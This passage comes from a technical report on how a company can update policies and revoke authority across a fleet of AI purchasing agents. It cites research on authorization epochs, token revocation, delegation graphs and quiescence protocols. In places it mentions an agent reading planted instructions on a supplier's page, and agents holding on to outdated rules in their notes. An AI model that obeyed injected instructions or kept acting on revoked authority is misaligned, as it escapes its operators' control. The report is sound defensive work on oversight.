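30 calls × 1,200 instances = 36,000 calls across the fleet.

If the ages of the stored decisions are evenly spread, the expected total is half that, 18,000. Most of these calls are searches, but the worst case still includes 6,000 orders even if the gateway limits each instance to one order a minute. Those orders could total $30 million under the old limit, compared with $3 million under the new one, unless a shared budget stopped them first.

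Delays between components add up. If the policy service fetches new versions every 2 minutes, it could give the gateway an answer from version 7 just before 12:02, and the gateway could reuse that answer until almost 12:07. The maximum then rises to 42 calls per instance, or 50,400 in all. A limit written into a token lasts until the token expires, even if answers are cached only briefly.

A shorter cache involves the same trade-off as a shorter token lifetime. The table assumes one stored decision per instance.

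| Cache lifetime | Most calls per instance after noon | Most calls across the fleet | Policy queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 | 36,000 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 3,600 | 40 |
| No cache | 0 | 0 | 120 |

The company can keep the 5-minute cache and still enforce a new policy quickly if the gateway stores the policy version with each decision. When the gateway receives the new minimum version, 8, it ignores every cached decision from version 7. The control plane has to send only that number, and if the message is lost, the old decisions still expire within 5 minutes. The policy service must be able to handle the load, because all 1,200 instances will need a new decision within about ten seconds.

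### Why signed policy also needs an expiry date and rollback protection

The signature on version 7 is still valid after noon. If a technician restores a gateway from last week's backup, or an attacker sends it an old file, the gateway can verify version 7 and apply the $5,000 limit again.

To prevent this, each gateway should store the highest version number it has accepted and reject anything lower. An expiry date alone would not be enough. If version 7 expires at nine the next morning, someone could bring it back at three in the afternoon and use it for another 18 hours. But a gateway that lost its connection before noon never received version 8, so comparing numbers won't make it reject version 7. Only the expiry date stops it from using version 7 indefinitely. Mindburn recommends both controls and takes the model from The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates securely.

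A newly installed gateway has no record of earlier versions, so it should get the current minimum version from the control plane before it allows any request.

Short expiry times require the company to re-sign the policy even when it hasn't changed. If each signature lasts an hour and the company renews it every 15 minutes, a disconnected gateway stops within an hour, and the signing service can be down for up to 45 minutes before the policy on any connected gateway expires.

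### Old instructions in an agent's context and memory

A gateway can apply the $500 limit to an agent whose instructions still list a limit of $5,000. It can't apply a rule such as "do not tell one supplier what another has quoted", because it would have to judge the meaning of every message. If version 8 changes such a rule, the change takes effect only when the model reads the new text and follows it. The company should therefore record whether software outside the model enforces each changed rule, because updating the gateway to version 8 doesn't show that agents follow the rules this software doesn't enforce.

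Adding the new policy to a running session leaves the old text in place, and an agent that keeps its own notes may preserve the wrong version. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested this with 78 questions about facts that had changed during a conversation, such as where someone lived. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the whole conversation in view, but only 77% when it had to rely on its own notes of up to 300 characters. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini dropped from 82% to 63%.

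Longer histories made this worse. On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the conversation was 24 times longer, and allowing 24 times as much space for notes did not improve accuracy. In most errors, the notes had lost the relevant fact or kept the old one. Patel tested personal facts, not company rules, and most agents have much more space for notes than 300 characters. Still, a purchasing agent that summarises weeks of work on the pump overhaul faces the same problem.

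Leading models made no mistakes when an update was explicit ("X is now Y") and they could see the full history. A notice to running agents should therefore name both values: "The limit per order is now $500. This replaces the limit of $5,000." The harness should also insert the current limit every time it calls the model, so that the agent doesn't have to rely on its notes. If the harness labels each note with the policy version in force when it was written, it can hold back notes about limits from older versions. It will probably still miss indirect traces of an old limit, such as a record that a $3,200 order went through.

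### Tasks already under way

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* cites an example from the security organisation OWASP that is much like the purchasing company's case. A procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase workflow, the user's spending limit then falls, and the workflow continues with the earlier token. OWASP recommends a new authorisation for each action. For a task in progress, the company can let the agent finish under the old version, pause it and authorise the remaining actions again, or restart it.

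Finishing a task under the old version makes sense when stopping would do more harm than following the old rule. Suppose an agent has bought three of four matching pump seals, and the fourth costs $650, which is more than version 8 allows. The owner can approve that one order, with a deadline, and move the agent to version 8 for everything else. Leaving the agent entirely on version 7 would also let it spend $5,000 on something unrelated.

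Pausing keeps the work already done. The harness stops the agent at a safe checkpoint, discards all pending authorisations and requests a new decision for each remaining action. But the agent also keeps its old plans and may try to patch them when it should start over. In a restart, the harness opens a new session with the version 8 instructions and carries over only facts from the company's records, such as orders placed, money reserved and quotes received. The agent may repeat some searches, but it no longer has the text of the old session.

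*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how groups of agents handled a policy change. Each test had 240 runs, and in 120 of them the new policy permitted the action the task required.

| Test | What the agents worked from | Prohibited actions carried out | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stored copy of the old policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| First | Current policy, reread before proposing | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
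| First | Reread policy, plus a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |
| Second | Current policy, reread before proposing | 0 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Second | Old proposal, plus a version check | 0 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Second | Old proposal, a version check and one chance to correct it | 0 of 240 | 0 of 120 |

The last row is the most relevant to pausing. The system told the agents what was out of date and let them try again, but none produced an acceptable new proposal. Agents that planned from the current policy completed every permitted action. This favours restarting, or at least making the agent plan again from the new policy. However, the tasks were artificial, the agents had only one retry, and a corrected proposal had to meet strict format requirements. The models were also older, so current models may recover more often.

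The version check in the first test stopped one prohibited action but also blocked 37 permitted ones, apparently because many requests lacked valid references to the current policy and to the data they were based on. At the purchasing company, the harness should attach the version number and similar references itself, so the model can't mistype them.

### Authority epochs

A new policy version doesn't necessarily change every agent's permissions. If version 9 changes only the rules for booking travel, the agents buying pump parts don't need to stop. ACCA therefore gives each agent an authority epoch, a number that rises only when that agent's permissions change. Every purchasing agent's epoch would rise with version 8 and stay the same with version 9.

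The epoch can also rise while the policy stays the same. In one of ACCA's tests, a simulated trading agent had permission to place orders of up to $10,000 on its own, based on an evaluation under normal market conditions. When market conditions were no longer normal, the system reduced the limit to $1,000, required human approval and raised the epoch from 1 to 2.

In the full design, a request carries a protected record of its authorisation. The record names the agent, the action, the resource and the exact parameters (or a digest of them), and includes a validity period and the epoch at the time of authorisation. Where relevant, it also refers to an approval or a delegation. Just before the action takes effect, the enforcement point compares the record with the current state. It rejects the request if:

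- the epoch differs from the current one
- any other version number the action requires is out of date, or the enforcement point can't check it
- the parameters have changed
- the authorisation has expired.

If the company authorises an order at 11:50 under epoch 41 and the order leaves the queue at 18:00, the enforcement point rejects it because version 8 has raised the epoch to 42. The agent can't update the old record, so it has to request authorisation again, and the new decision applies the $500 limit.

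An approval can be withdrawn without changing the agent's epoch. Suppose a buyer approves one $700 order and withdraws the approval ten minutes later. The agent's general limit stays at $500, so its epoch doesn't change, and a check of the epoch alone would let the order through. ACCA uses a separate number, the authorisation-basis version, which rises when a supporting condition changes but the agent's general authority does not, such as when an approval is withdrawn or the thing the agent is about to alter changes state. Alternatively, the enforcement point can look up the approval directly.

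During a changeover, when some of the items supporting a request date from version 7 and others from version 8, the enforcement point should check that they belong together, as well as checking each one separately. Santos-Grueiro shows that a request can pass every individual check by combining a current approval from one authorisation with a live grant from another, even though nobody authorised that combination.

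Because one epoch covers all of an agent's permissions, a change to any of them invalidates everything the agent has pending. For example, cutting the order limit to $500 also cancels the authorisation for a $90 order in the queue. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) requires a system to reject outdated grants, but also to keep applying those that are current or that it has authorised again. The company could meet the second requirement by automatically resubmitting every pending order for a new decision, and the $90 order would then pass.

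The design has had only a limited test. The prototype authorised an action under epoch 1, raised the epoch to 2 and then presented the old authorisation to a gateway on the same system. The gateway rejected it, and a simulated broker received no orders. In a control test, an irrelevant change (a new colour theme for a dashboard) did not change the epoch, and the action went ahead. The tests did not cover a real queue, an outside provider or the use of basis versions to invalidate approvals. Comparing two epochs took less than a tenth of a microsecond, excluding the time needed to fetch the current epoch over a network.

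The test also did not show what happens if the epoch changes between the check and the action. *Consumer-Time Validity* requires the check and the write to form one indivisible step. The purchasing company can do this in its own ordering database by comparing the epoch and recording the order in a single transaction. It can't do so with a supplier's system unless the supplier cooperates. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that waiting for a person's approval lengthens the time between the check and the action.

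### The new enemy problem

An agent that keeps access to a price list for 5 minutes too long does less harm if it sees only prices it could have read that morning than if it sees prices added after the company removed its access. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019) call the second case the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar*, which describes the system that stores and checks permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube.

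In their example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document and then asks Charlie to add new text to it. If a server checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new text. A related error can occur when Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves new documents into it. If a server applies those two changes in the wrong order, Bob can see the new documents.

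Zanzibar could prevent both by consulting the very latest permissions for every request, but its servers are spread around the world and would have to wait for each other. It uses consistency tokens, called zookies, to avoid most of this waiting:

1. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may do so. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie, which contains a timestamp later than Alice's removal of Bob.
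2. The service stores the zookie together with the new text.
3. When Bob tries to read the text, the service sends the zookie with its request. Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as that timestamp, so it sees that Alice has removed him.

The timestamps must reflect the true order of events, even when different servers record those events. Zanzibar gets them from Spanner, Google's global database, which guarantees this order. A server can use any copy of the permissions that is recent enough, often a local one. Zanzibar answered more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

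Even with zookies, some withdrawals of access don't take effect immediately. Bob may still be able to read the old text for a short time, because its zookie predates his removal. If a service sends no zookie, Zanzibar uses a reasonably recent copy of the permissions, which may also be too old.

The purchasing company can use the same idea on a smaller scale. When a buyer saves a new price agreement at 12:01, the document service stores the number of the latest permission change with it. The gateway then does not use a stored permission decision older than that change for the agreement, but it can still use one for last month's catalogue. Placing an order is itself the write that corresponds to Charlie's save, so the ordering service should always check the latest permissions.

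### When the policy server is unreachable

If the gateway can't reach the policy server, it can refuse requests (fail closed), allow them (fail open), or keep using its last policy for a limited time. The third option is a compromise that suits actions with little potential for harm. Mindburn proposes a maximum policy age for each type of action. Once the policy is older than that, the gateway refuses the action, passes it to a person, or allows it if the policy explicitly permits this during an outage. Without such a limit, a temporary exception could last as long as the outage.

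For the purchasing company, the rules might be:

| Action | During an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the public catalogue | Allow for up to an hour under the last policy | A mistake does little harm |
| Read a confidential price agreement | Refuse once the last policy check is 5 minutes old | Nobody can undo a disclosure |
| Place an order | Hold it for a buyer | The buyer can check the current limit |
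| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Refuse | One mistake can affect many later payments |
| Cancel an order the same instance placed within the past hour | Allow and record | It usually reduces what the company has committed |

Each of the 400 purchasing agents, together with its sub-agents, places ten orders a day, so the fleet places about 83 orders in ten minutes of an eight-hour day. Holding those orders during a 10-minute outage would give buyers about 42 minutes of review, at 30 seconds an order. If the outage lasts all afternoon, the buyers will not keep up, and most orders will have to wait.

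For orders, supplier changes and confidential data, failing closed is worth the delay. Failing open would avoid refusals that are mostly unnecessary, since the policy probably hasn't changed during a short outage. But a company is most likely to tighten its policy during an incident, when its systems may also be failing, and an attacker who knows that the gateway fails open has a reason to cut its connection.

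For each decision, the gateway should record which policy it used, how old that policy was and why it allowed or refused the request. The company can then find every order that went through on an outdated policy without piecing events together from several logs.

### Staged rollout and emergency rollback

A mistake in a policy can stop the whole fleet. In Redpanda's product, a rule that forbids something also blocks the request if the rule causes an error. A rule that reads a label without first checking that it exists would therefore block every item without that label. Redpanda's software rejects this mistake when someone saves the policy, but it can't check whether a valid rule does what the company intended.

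The company could limit the damage by rolling out version 8 in stages, first to 4 purchasing agents and their sub-agents (12 instances in all), then to 120, and then to the rest. Before the first stage, the gateway can evaluate each request under both versions, enforce only version 7, and log what version 8 would have refused. A parent and its sub-agents should switch at the same time. Otherwise, a parent with a $500 limit could pass a $3,000 order to a sub-agent that still has the old, higher limit.

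When a change is meant to withdraw a permission, staging it leaves some instances with that permission for longer. While 12 instances run with the $500 limit, the other 1,188 can still spend $5,000. The company should apply the lower limit to all 1,200 instances at once, as a simple ceiling at the gateway, and stage the more complicated parts of version 8.

Changes to shared components can also bypass the stages. In Redpanda's product, several policies can use one template, and editing the template changes all of them. A permission can also widen without an edit if it covers a group of actions, such as everything called "update", and a later software release adds actions to that group. Redpanda therefore requires such a permission to name the type of resource it applies to. Prohibitions are exempt because a wider prohibition blocks more actions, which is the safer error.

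Suppose version 8 turns out to refuse every order without a part number. The quickest fix is to reinstate version 7, but that would also restore the $5,000 limit. If version 8 had removed a supplier suspected of fraud, agents could order from that supplier again. Reusing the number 7 would also make the morning's stored decisions and queued orders valid again, because they would match the current version.

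The company should instead publish version 9, which drops the faulty rule, restores version 7's wording where necessary, and keeps the $500 limit and the supplier ban. The gateways can accept it without turning off rollback protection because 9 is higher than 8. In ACCA's trading test, the system similarly restored an agent's earlier authority under epoch 3 when market conditions returned to normal, so an authorisation from epoch 1 would still have failed the check.

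People have to prepare version 9 carefully while they are in a hurry. The company can make this easier by keeping withdrawn permissions in a separate list that overrides every policy version, so that no rollback can restore them by accident. Mindburn allows a true rollback only under an explicit emergency policy. If the company does roll back, it should set the old version to expire after an hour or so, limit it to the actions that version 8 wrongly blocked, and afterwards review every order that went through.

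## Revoking a grant and everything derived from it

Version 8 changed the limits for the whole fleet, but sometimes the purchasing company has to withdraw a single agent's authority, for example because a project has closed or somebody may have copied the agent's token. The agent may already have passed on some of that authority, so the company also has to deal with the sub-agents' tokens, the jobs they have queued and any access they have obtained at other companies.

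### Five ways to withdraw a grant

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published as the internet standard RFC 7009, defines a revocation endpoint, an address at the issuer where a program can report that it has finished with a token. The endpoint serves the program that holds the token, so the company needs an administrative function at its own issuer to revoke the token of an agent that doesn't cooperate. A request ends the named token and, "if applicable", other tokens based on the same authorisation. The company should therefore check whether ending an access token also ends the refresh token that could be used to get a new one. The request informs only the issuer, so a service that checks just the signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires.

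With introspection, the service asks the issuer about a token when an agent presents it. Under RFC 7662, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the issuer's answer covers whether the token is still active, what it permits, who authorised it and which program received it.

A revocation list contains the identifiers of withdrawn tokens that have not yet expired. The issuer publishes the list, and each service downloads it at regular intervals. Certificate authorities have long withdrawn certificates this way.

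The issuer can also notify services as soon as it revokes something. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework describes how one organisation sends signed security events to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as a session ending or a credential changing. The receiver confirms each event, so the sender can resend any that go missing. The receiver can also request a test event to check whether a silent connection still works. The two organisations still have to agree on how an event identifies an agent and whether it covers that agent's sub-agents.

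Finally, the issuer can replace the key it uses to sign tokens. Once a service removes the old key, it rejects every token signed with it, including those of agents nobody meant to stop.

The following table assumes that the purchasing company has 20 services that accept its 60-minute tokens.

| Method | Longest time a revoked token still works | Load | If a message goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
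| Revocation endpoint alone | 60 minutes | One request per token | The caller gets no reply and can try again |
| Introspection at every call | Until the next call, plus any time for which the service stores answers | 120 queries a second | The service has to refuse the call or rely on an old answer |
| Revocation list, fetched every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 downloads a minute | The service uses its old list until that list expires |
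| Pushed events | Usually seconds | 20 messages per revocation | The token works until it expires, unless the sender tries again |
| Key rotation, with keys fetched every 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 downloads a minute, plus 1,200 new tokens at once | The service accepts all old tokens, and forged ones if someone has stolen the key |

The company can combine these methods. If only the ordering service queries the issuer, the issuer receives about one query every seven seconds over an eight-hour day. For searches, pushed events are fast enough, and the token's expiry limits the damage if an event is lost. Key rotation disrupts the whole fleet, so it makes sense as a way of revoking access mainly when someone may have copied the signing key.

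### A queued payment after the parent loses its grant

RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, lets a program exchange one token for another. Suppose PA-217 receives a token at noon that expires at 13:00. At 12:10 its harness exchanges that token with the issuer for one that lets a sub-agent pay invoices of up to $500. The new token names the sub-agent and the buyer it acts for, and also expires at 13:00. At 12:20 the sub-agent submits a $450 payment, which the payment service accepts and queues for 18:00. At 12:30 the company revokes PA-217's grant.

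RFC 8693 treats the exchange as a single event that creates no lasting link between the two tokens. The issuer's software therefore determines whether the sub-agent's token ends when its parent's does.

| Method | PA-217's token | The sub-agent's token | The payment at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation endpoint alone | Works until 13:00 | Works until 13:00 | Goes out |
| Introspection at every call | Fails at the next call | Works until 13:00, unless the issuer recorded its origin | Goes out |
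| Revocation list | Fails by 12:35 | Works until 13:00, unless the issuer lists it too | Goes out |
| Pushed event | Fails within seconds | Fails within seconds if the event covers sub-agents | Goes out, unless the payment service searches its queue when the event arrives |
| Key rotation | Fails by 12:40 | Fails by 12:40 | Goes out |

The payment service accepted the job while the token was valid and now relies on its own record. At 18:00, it has to check whether the grant behind the payment is still in force. Checking the token with the issuer would not help, because the token expired at 13:00 and the issuer would report it as inactive even if the company had revoked nothing. The service would then block legitimate payments too.

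To make that possible, the issuer can give the original grant an identifier, such as G-217, and copy it into every token derived from that grant. The payment service saves the identifier with each job. A single instruction to refuse G-217 then applies to the parent agent, the sub-agent and the queued jobs.

Zhou and Zhang mention other things that can outlast the grant, including stored results that remain readable after an agent has lost access to their source, and retries of operations whose outcome is unknown. Retries are especially awkward because they may come from a program with no connection to the agent, such as a delivery service that resends messages automatically.

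### The order in which to cut access

If staff revoke the sub-agent's token first, PA-217 may simply request another. Its harness finds that a sub-agent has failed and starts a replacement, as its developers intended. The company should instead work from the source of the authority outwards:

1. Stop the issuer from creating anything new under G-217, including renewals, exchanges and registrations.
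2. Tell the services to refuse G-217, starting with payments and orders. This also stops tokens that staff have not yet found.
3. List everything that descends from the grant, including sub-agents, tokens, queued jobs, schedules and access at other companies.
4. Revoke each item on the list and put the queued jobs on hold.
5. Replace any password or key that the agent could read.

The company can start the first two steps together. The list has to wait until the issuer has stopped, or it could be out of date before staff finish it. Replacing keys comes last because an agent that can still open the key store would read the new one.

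Outside issuers need the same instruction as the company's own. A supplier's issuer may check only the signature and expiry time of PA-217's token before exchanging it. It could then issue a new 60-minute token at 12:59, and PA-217 would keep its access to the supplier until 13:59, almost an hour and a half after the revocation.

### The gap between checking and acting

The company may still revoke G-217 after the payment service checks the grant but before it pays. Moving the check closer to the payment narrows this gap but can't close it while the two are separate steps.

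Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks an action's authority in the same indivisible step that makes the action permanent. At that moment, at least one complete justification must hold. It consists of:

- a live grant for exactly this action
- the facts on which the approval depended, such as the version of the invoice
- any earlier steps that had to finish first
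- a match between the approved action and the one the service is about to carry out
- a path that nobody has cancelled, such as a sub-agent that is still part of the task.

All five must belong to the same authorisation. If one justification has lapsed but another is complete, the action may go ahead, so revoking one buyer's approval doesn't block a payment that a second buyer has properly approved.

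Santos-Grueiro tested each type of protection with 12 legitimate and 12 unauthorised requests across three small services. Without protection, all 12 unauthorised requests succeeded. Rereading the state of the resource just before the write still let 9 through, including all 3 whose authority ended after the check. Checking and writing in one step stopped all 12 and let every legitimate request through.

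Refusing an action at the last moment doesn't have to waste the agent's work. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 prepared software releases, and the owner revoked the approval without telling them. A release service that checked only the state of the files published all 12 releases. One that also checked the approval published none, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent then published to a staging site for which it had separate approval. The agent's instructions had named the staging site as an alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents will find alternatives by themselves.

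When the grant and the payment belong to different services, one database transaction can't cover both, so Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation. The approval service issues a permit for one exact action, and the payment service uses up the permit in the same step as the payment. The permit works once and expires quickly. If the company revokes the grant after the approval service has issued the permit, the payment can still go out until the permit expires. For a permit with lifetime τ, and clocks that are each within ε of a common time, the longest gap is

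τ + 2ε.

With a lifetime of 300 milliseconds and clocks accurate to 1 millisecond, that comes to 302 milliseconds.

If a permit's lifetime is too short, legitimate actions fail. In a test on cloud machines with 16 programs working at once on separate records, about 96% of actions finished within 100 milliseconds and more than 99% within 300. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its change made the other permits out of date. A longer lifetime would not have prevented this. The process took about 50 milliseconds, and the authorisation software added less than a millisecond on average compared with a simpler check that used the same permits.

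In the tests with separate services, every revocation came before the approval service had issued a permit. Santos-Grueiro tested the most relevant case, revocation during a permit's lifetime, only with simulated clock ticks, so the 302-millisecond limit depends on a proof and on the accuracy of the clocks. There is no comparable limit if a bank doesn't accept such permits, because once the bank has the request, the company can only ask it to cancel.

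### Deciding which agents lose their authority

So far, every descendant of the grant has had only one source of authority. But suppose PA-217 and PA-301 both delegate work to a price-checking agent, which delegates delivery questions to a freight agent at a haulage firm. If the company withdraws PA-217's delegation to the price checker and cuts off everything below it, PA-301 unintentionally loses the service too. If PA-217 were the only source and the company revoked only the agents in its own register, the freight agent would keep working at the haulage firm.

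Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for withdrawing one such link. Let G be the network of delegations, e the withdrawn link and reach(G) the set of agents that have at least one unbroken chain of authority from an original authoriser. The agents that should lose their authority are

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

meaning those that had a chain before and have none afterwards. With PA-301 still delegating to the price checker, T(e) is empty, and both the price checker and the freight agent carry on.

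When a company withdraws several links, it needs to calculate their combined effect. If it withdraws both PA-217's and PA-301's links to the price checker but considers each separately, the other link still supports the price checker each time, so no agent appears to lose permissions. The company must remove both links before calculating to see that the price checker and the freight agent lose permissions. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random networks and found that adding up separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The mistake matters most when a company closes a project or responds to an incident, since it then withdraws many links at once.

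The haulage company may not want to rely on the purchasing company's word, and neither may want to disclose its whole network. VERA therefore divides the agents into those that keep their authority and those that lose it, with evidence for each. An unbroken chain of signed delegations shows that an agent keeps its authority. To show that an agent loses it, the agent's operator signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, so that nobody can hide a surviving one. The two groups together must match a signed roster of all the agents. In tests, the software rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation. For a network of 1,000 agents, dividing the agents took about a millisecond and verifying the evidence took about a quarter of a second.

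Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, and in 13 of them at least one agent had several parents. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single link:

| Method | Correct results | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke everything below the link | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where it had another parent |
| Revoke only within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed to another organisation |
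| VERA | 100% | None |

VERA scored perfectly because the test used VERA's formula to define the correct result. The figures show how far the two simpler methods can depart from that result, but not how often they do so in practice, because the researchers chose the workflows.

The rule applies only where any one chain of authority is enough. If an agent needs approval from both a buyer and the finance department, losing either approval should stop it, so the company needs a different formula. VERA also assumes that operators will not sign contradictory evidence, and it relies on other software to deliver revocations. Until a haulage company receives a revocation, its check will still show that its freight agent is authorised, even though the check is working correctly.

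### Root-scoped quiescence

The price checker can keep working for PA-301, but its queue may still hold a job from PA-217. The company has to end that job without ending the agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, published in September 2026, sets a condition for concluding that this has succeeded, which it calls root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original authorisation. Quiescence means that no service will accept further actions under the revoked root, and that somebody has accounted for every relevant action a service accepted before it began refusing them.

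The protocol has six steps:

1. **Cut the root.** The issuer retires the root's current epoch and, from then on, creates no authority under it. In the same transaction it freezes a list of every service and channel that the root's work can reach, and of every message still in transit.
2. **Find the dependent work.** Each job has a record of the authorisation it is using, so the system can separate PA-217's jobs from PA-301's.
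3. **Install barriers.** Each service puts a barrier in front of its final decision and refuses any later action under the old root.
4. **Account for messages.** Every message between services has its own identifier and must end as accepted, refused or expired.
5. **Collect reports.** Each service signs a statement about its barrier, its open jobs and the actions it accepted earlier.
6. **Combine the reports.** A verifier issues a certificate only if the reports are complete and agree with each other.

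Messages need their own step because separate reports from each service can all be correct and still miss a message in transit. The ordering service may report that it has nothing left to send, and the payment service that it has received nothing, while a payment request is on its way between them.

For jobs with more than one source of authority, the system records each minimal set of authorisations that would be sufficient. Let A be PA-217's root and B be PA-301's. A job with the sets {A} and {B} can continue under B after the company revokes A, but only if the system makes a new decision and switches the job over in one step, without widening what it may do. A job with the single set {A, B} needs both roots, so it has to stop. This covers joint approval, which VERA's rule leaves out.

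The cut and the barriers happen at different times. Suppose the company cuts the root at 12:30:00 and the payment service installs its barrier at 12:30:08. A payment that the service accepted at 12:30:05 counts as an earlier action if the service can prove that the payment came before the barrier. The proof relies on the order of events in the service's own log, so the issuer and the payment service don't need to compare clocks.

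The verifier can reach three verdicts. "Quiescent" requires complete evidence. "Not quiescent" means the evidence includes something that can still act or remains unaccounted for. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, and waiting longer never turns this verdict into "quiescent". The verdict is always "indeterminate" when a service can neither list its open work nor refuse it, because the other services' reports don't show whether that work has ended.

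Some actions can still take effect after a certificate is issued. If the payment service made its last authorisation decision at 12:20, when it queued the $450 payment, the protocol treats the payment as already committed. The company could receive a valid certificate in the afternoon and the money could still leave at 18:00. To prevent this, either the payment service has to make its final decision at 18:00, when the barrier will apply, or the company has to cancel the job.

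The guarantee depends on nine assumptions, and showing that the process eventually finishes requires two more. The hardest to meet are that the list of services is complete, that every job has an accurate record of its authority, and that every service can enforce a barrier. A company can meet these for its own systems, but probably not for every supplier's.

The tests covered 17 cases on a local ledger, with no outside provider. The late action still went through in the two cases where the software only requested and received confirmation of a cancellation, and in the one case with a cut but no barrier. In the two cases with both a cut and a barrier, the service refused the late action, and refused it again after a restart and when a process tried to use an old copy of the records. A separate checking program rejected all 44 deliberately altered records. The tests confirm that the barrier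 stops the late action. It is still unknown whether real payment providers could supply the necessary evidence.

### Restricting an agent before revoking its credentials

Sometimes the company only suspects a problem. A monitoring system might report that PA-217 has read planted instructions on a supplier's page, but investigating could take an hour. Revoking the whole grant would end a lot of legitimate work, but doing nothing would let the agent keep spending.

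Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose limiting what an agent can use while its credentials remain valid. They distinguish the operations that an agent has received through a chain of delegation, D, from those it may use at time t, E(t), and require that

E(t) ⊆ D.

A security report can therefore shrink the set of usable permissions, and a later report can restore it, but never beyond the original delegation. The affected branch of work can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. In jail mode, an agent might still read diagnostic material but could not write, publish or delegate. The mode only affects permissions, so isolating the program requires a separate sandbox.

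A report about one agent affects the agents above and below it in the chain. If PA-217 may be compromised, the gateway can let its sub-agents search the catalogue but stop them from placing orders, even though their own tokens and behaviour haven't changed. If a sub-agent reads the suspicious page, the gateway can also reassess what PA-217 does with that sub-agent's results. PA-217's unrelated tasks continue.

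If a required report from the monitor is missing or too old, the gateway fails closed. An attacker therefore can't get requests through by blocking the reports, but legitimate work also stops when the monitor is down.

Khan and Syed assume that the delegation records are reliable, that every protected operation passes through the gateway and that someone else detects the compromise. They support the design with logical arguments and six worked cases, but made no measurements. Among other comparisons, they recommend that future work compare the design with a system that applies ordinary authorisation to each request. A company could feed reports about a parent agent into an existing policy engine and get many of the same decisions, so the benefit of a dedicated system is uncertain.

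Restriction suits an early stage, when the company may have to change its mind. The company can restrict PA-217's branch on suspicion, use VERA's rule to work out who loses authority if the suspicion proves right, and then cut the root and install barriers. The reports that *Agent-ZTA* relies on won't stop an operation already in progress, so the company should hold queued payments when it restricts the branch.

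### What revocation achieves at each stage of an operation

| Stage | Example | Effect of revocation | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | An order the sub-agent plans to place at 15:00 | Prevents the order if the service checks the current grant | Give the job to another agent if it still needs doing |
| In flight | A payment in the queue, or a request that has reached the bank | Stops it only if a check remains before the final step | Hold the queue and ask the bank what happened |
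| Completed and reversible | An order the supplier will cancel free of charge until Friday | None on the order itself | Decide whether to cancel, and do so before Friday |
| Completed and irreversible | A confidential price list that the agent has sent to a competitor | Prevents a second disclosure | Warn those affected and limit the consequences |

Operations in flight need attention first, because they can become irreversible while staff investigate. Holding a queued job is usually better than deleting it, because the buyer may want to make the payment under a new grant and the record helps show what the agent was doing. If the bank has received a request but not answered, the money stays reserved in the shared budget, as for any order whose outcome is unknown.

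Reversing a completed action also requires authority. After the revocation, PA-217 can't cancel its own orders, which is sensible if somebody else may be controlling it. The company can give the task to a buyer, or to a separate program with the same kind of narrow clean-up token that it issues for interrupted orders, limited to orders placed under G-217. The company should sort those orders by cancellation deadline, since an order that the supplier ships this afternoon is more urgent than one that staff can still cancel next week.

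A reversal may also be incomplete, because the supplier might charge a fee or another agent might already have booked transport for the parts. Cancelling every order the agent placed could be a mistake, since an order from 12:15 may have been proper even if the company revoked the agent's grant at 12:30.

Information an agent has already read belongs in the last row of the table, because revocation doesn't remove it from the agent's notes or another agent's inbox. Commit-time authorization and root-scoped quiescence both explicitly exclude such information from their guarantees.

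### The Salesloft Drift breach

A breach in August 2025 showed the same problem across hundreds of organisations. Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, helps businesses sort sales enquiries. Each business had given Drift tokens for its own account at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Attackers stole those tokens and used them to copy data. The agent itself did nothing outside its instructions.

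Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives the main dates:

| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The attackers begin using the tokens |
| 17 or 18 | The last reported misuse |
| 20 | Drift revokes its credentials |
| 23 | Cloudflare, one of the affected customers, receives notice |

More than 700 organisations were affected. Each accepted Drift's tokens independently, and according to Kolhe, they had no shared way to learn that the tokens were compromised. Kolhe concludes that organisations need revocation signals that reach every connected company at once.

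The dates support only part of that conclusion. Twelve days passed between the first misuse and the revocation, and the last reported misuse came about two days before the revocation. Earlier detection would have prevented the copying. Faster signals on 20 August would have come after it and would only have given Cloudflare three more days to investigate. Kolhe also works for Okta, which sells some of the products the article recommends.

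If one customer had noticed the misuse on 9 August, shared signals could also have let it warn the others. Customers would have to send events as well as receive them, and somebody would have to judge whether a warning is reliable enough to cut off an integration that hundreds of companies use.

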